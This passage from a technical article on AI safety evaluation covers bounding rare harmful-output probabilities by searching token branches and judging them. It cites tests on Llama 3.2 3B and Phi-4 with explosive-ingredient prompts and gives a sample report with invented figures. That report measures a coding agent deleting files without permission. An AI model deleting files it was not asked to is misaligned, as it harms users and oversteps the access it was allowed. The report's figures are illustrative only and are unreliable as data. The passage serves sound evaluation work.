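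The algorithm repeatedly extends the branch that looks most promising, based on the branch's probability and on how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful responses. When the judge flags a partial response, the algorithm adds that response's probability to the bound and stops exploring the branch. If the activations predict harmful responses poorly, the bound will be low but still correct.

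The guarantee holds only if the tester knows the exact token probabilities and if a flagged response counts as harmful however it continues. This second condition holds if the judge looks for forbidden words, as in three of the experiments, but not if a model can start to comply and then refuse. The bound applies only to the sampling settings in the test, which limited each choice to the 10 or 20 most likely tokens. It also covers everything the judge flags, so with a keyword judge it would include a warning that mentions a forbidden word.

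The bounds were too far apart to determine a probability. In an experiment that asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, the best lower bound was about 6 × 10⁻⁷, while the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at the same settings was 4.9%. For a similar request to Phi-4, the best lower bound was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper limit was 28%. Plain sampling found no hits in either experiment, so the distance from the bounds to the true probabilities is unknown.

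Each method could generate only about 1,000 tokens per setting. Judging by the upper limits, plain sampling produced as few as 11 responses. A thousand responses without a hit would have lowered the upper limit to about 0.4%. Each experiment covered ten combinations of settings and took about an hour on one H100 graphics processor. A longer search can only raise the lower bound.

A lower bound on the failure rate can show that a model isn't safe enough, but it can't prove that the model is safe. *BEAVER* (2025) and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) also give upper bounds, by counting every unexplored branch as a possible failure. To prove a rate below 10⁻⁵ this way, a tester would have to explore branches that hold 99.999% of the probability, which may be feasible for very short answers but not for essays. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives an upper bound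 that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, rather than with certainty. As with other statistical bounds, it doesn't cover inputs that differ from those used to calculate it.

### An example of a report

Readers can judge an estimate only if they know what it covers and how the tester checked it. Here is a report with invented figures for a coding agent that sometimes deletes files without permission:

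| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The agent deletes a file that the user didn't ask it to delete (rubric version 3, yes or no) |
| Input distribution | First messages drawn at random from two million that coding users sent in September 2026, in English and up to 2,000 tokens long |
| Target settings | Temperature 1, up to 4,000 tokens, file and shell tools in a fixed test environment |
| Method | Importance sampling: logged messages, with responses from an altered copy of the model |
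| Draws and hits | 20,000 draws, of which the judge flagged 400 and two people confirmed 310 |
| Judge's false positives | 90, about 0.5% of harmless transcripts (without the re-check, the estimate would have been 3.1 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Judge's misses | Sensitivity of about 85%, from 500 unflagged transcripts, mostly just below the cutoff, that people read |
| Effective sample size | 85 |
| Estimate | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ after correcting for misses |
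| 95% interval | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ before correcting for misses (bootstrap, sampling error only) |
| Check against plain sampling | Two confirmed hits in 100,000 runs, for an interval of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Check on known cases | 40 milder behaviors with rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²: 36 of the 95% intervals contained the true rate, and the worst estimate was six times too low |
| Known triggers missed | Three of 12, all of which needed a second user message |
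| Not searched | Other languages, longer messages, later turns, other tools, deliberate attacks |

The two estimates agree, but the plain-sampling interval allows a true rate six times higher. The method's intervals also seem slightly too narrow, given the result of 36 out of 40. The missed triggers are the clearest reason for caution, because real coding sessions usually last more than one message. The result supports a statement such as "about one unrequested deletion per 80,000 first messages", but not a statement about whole sessions.
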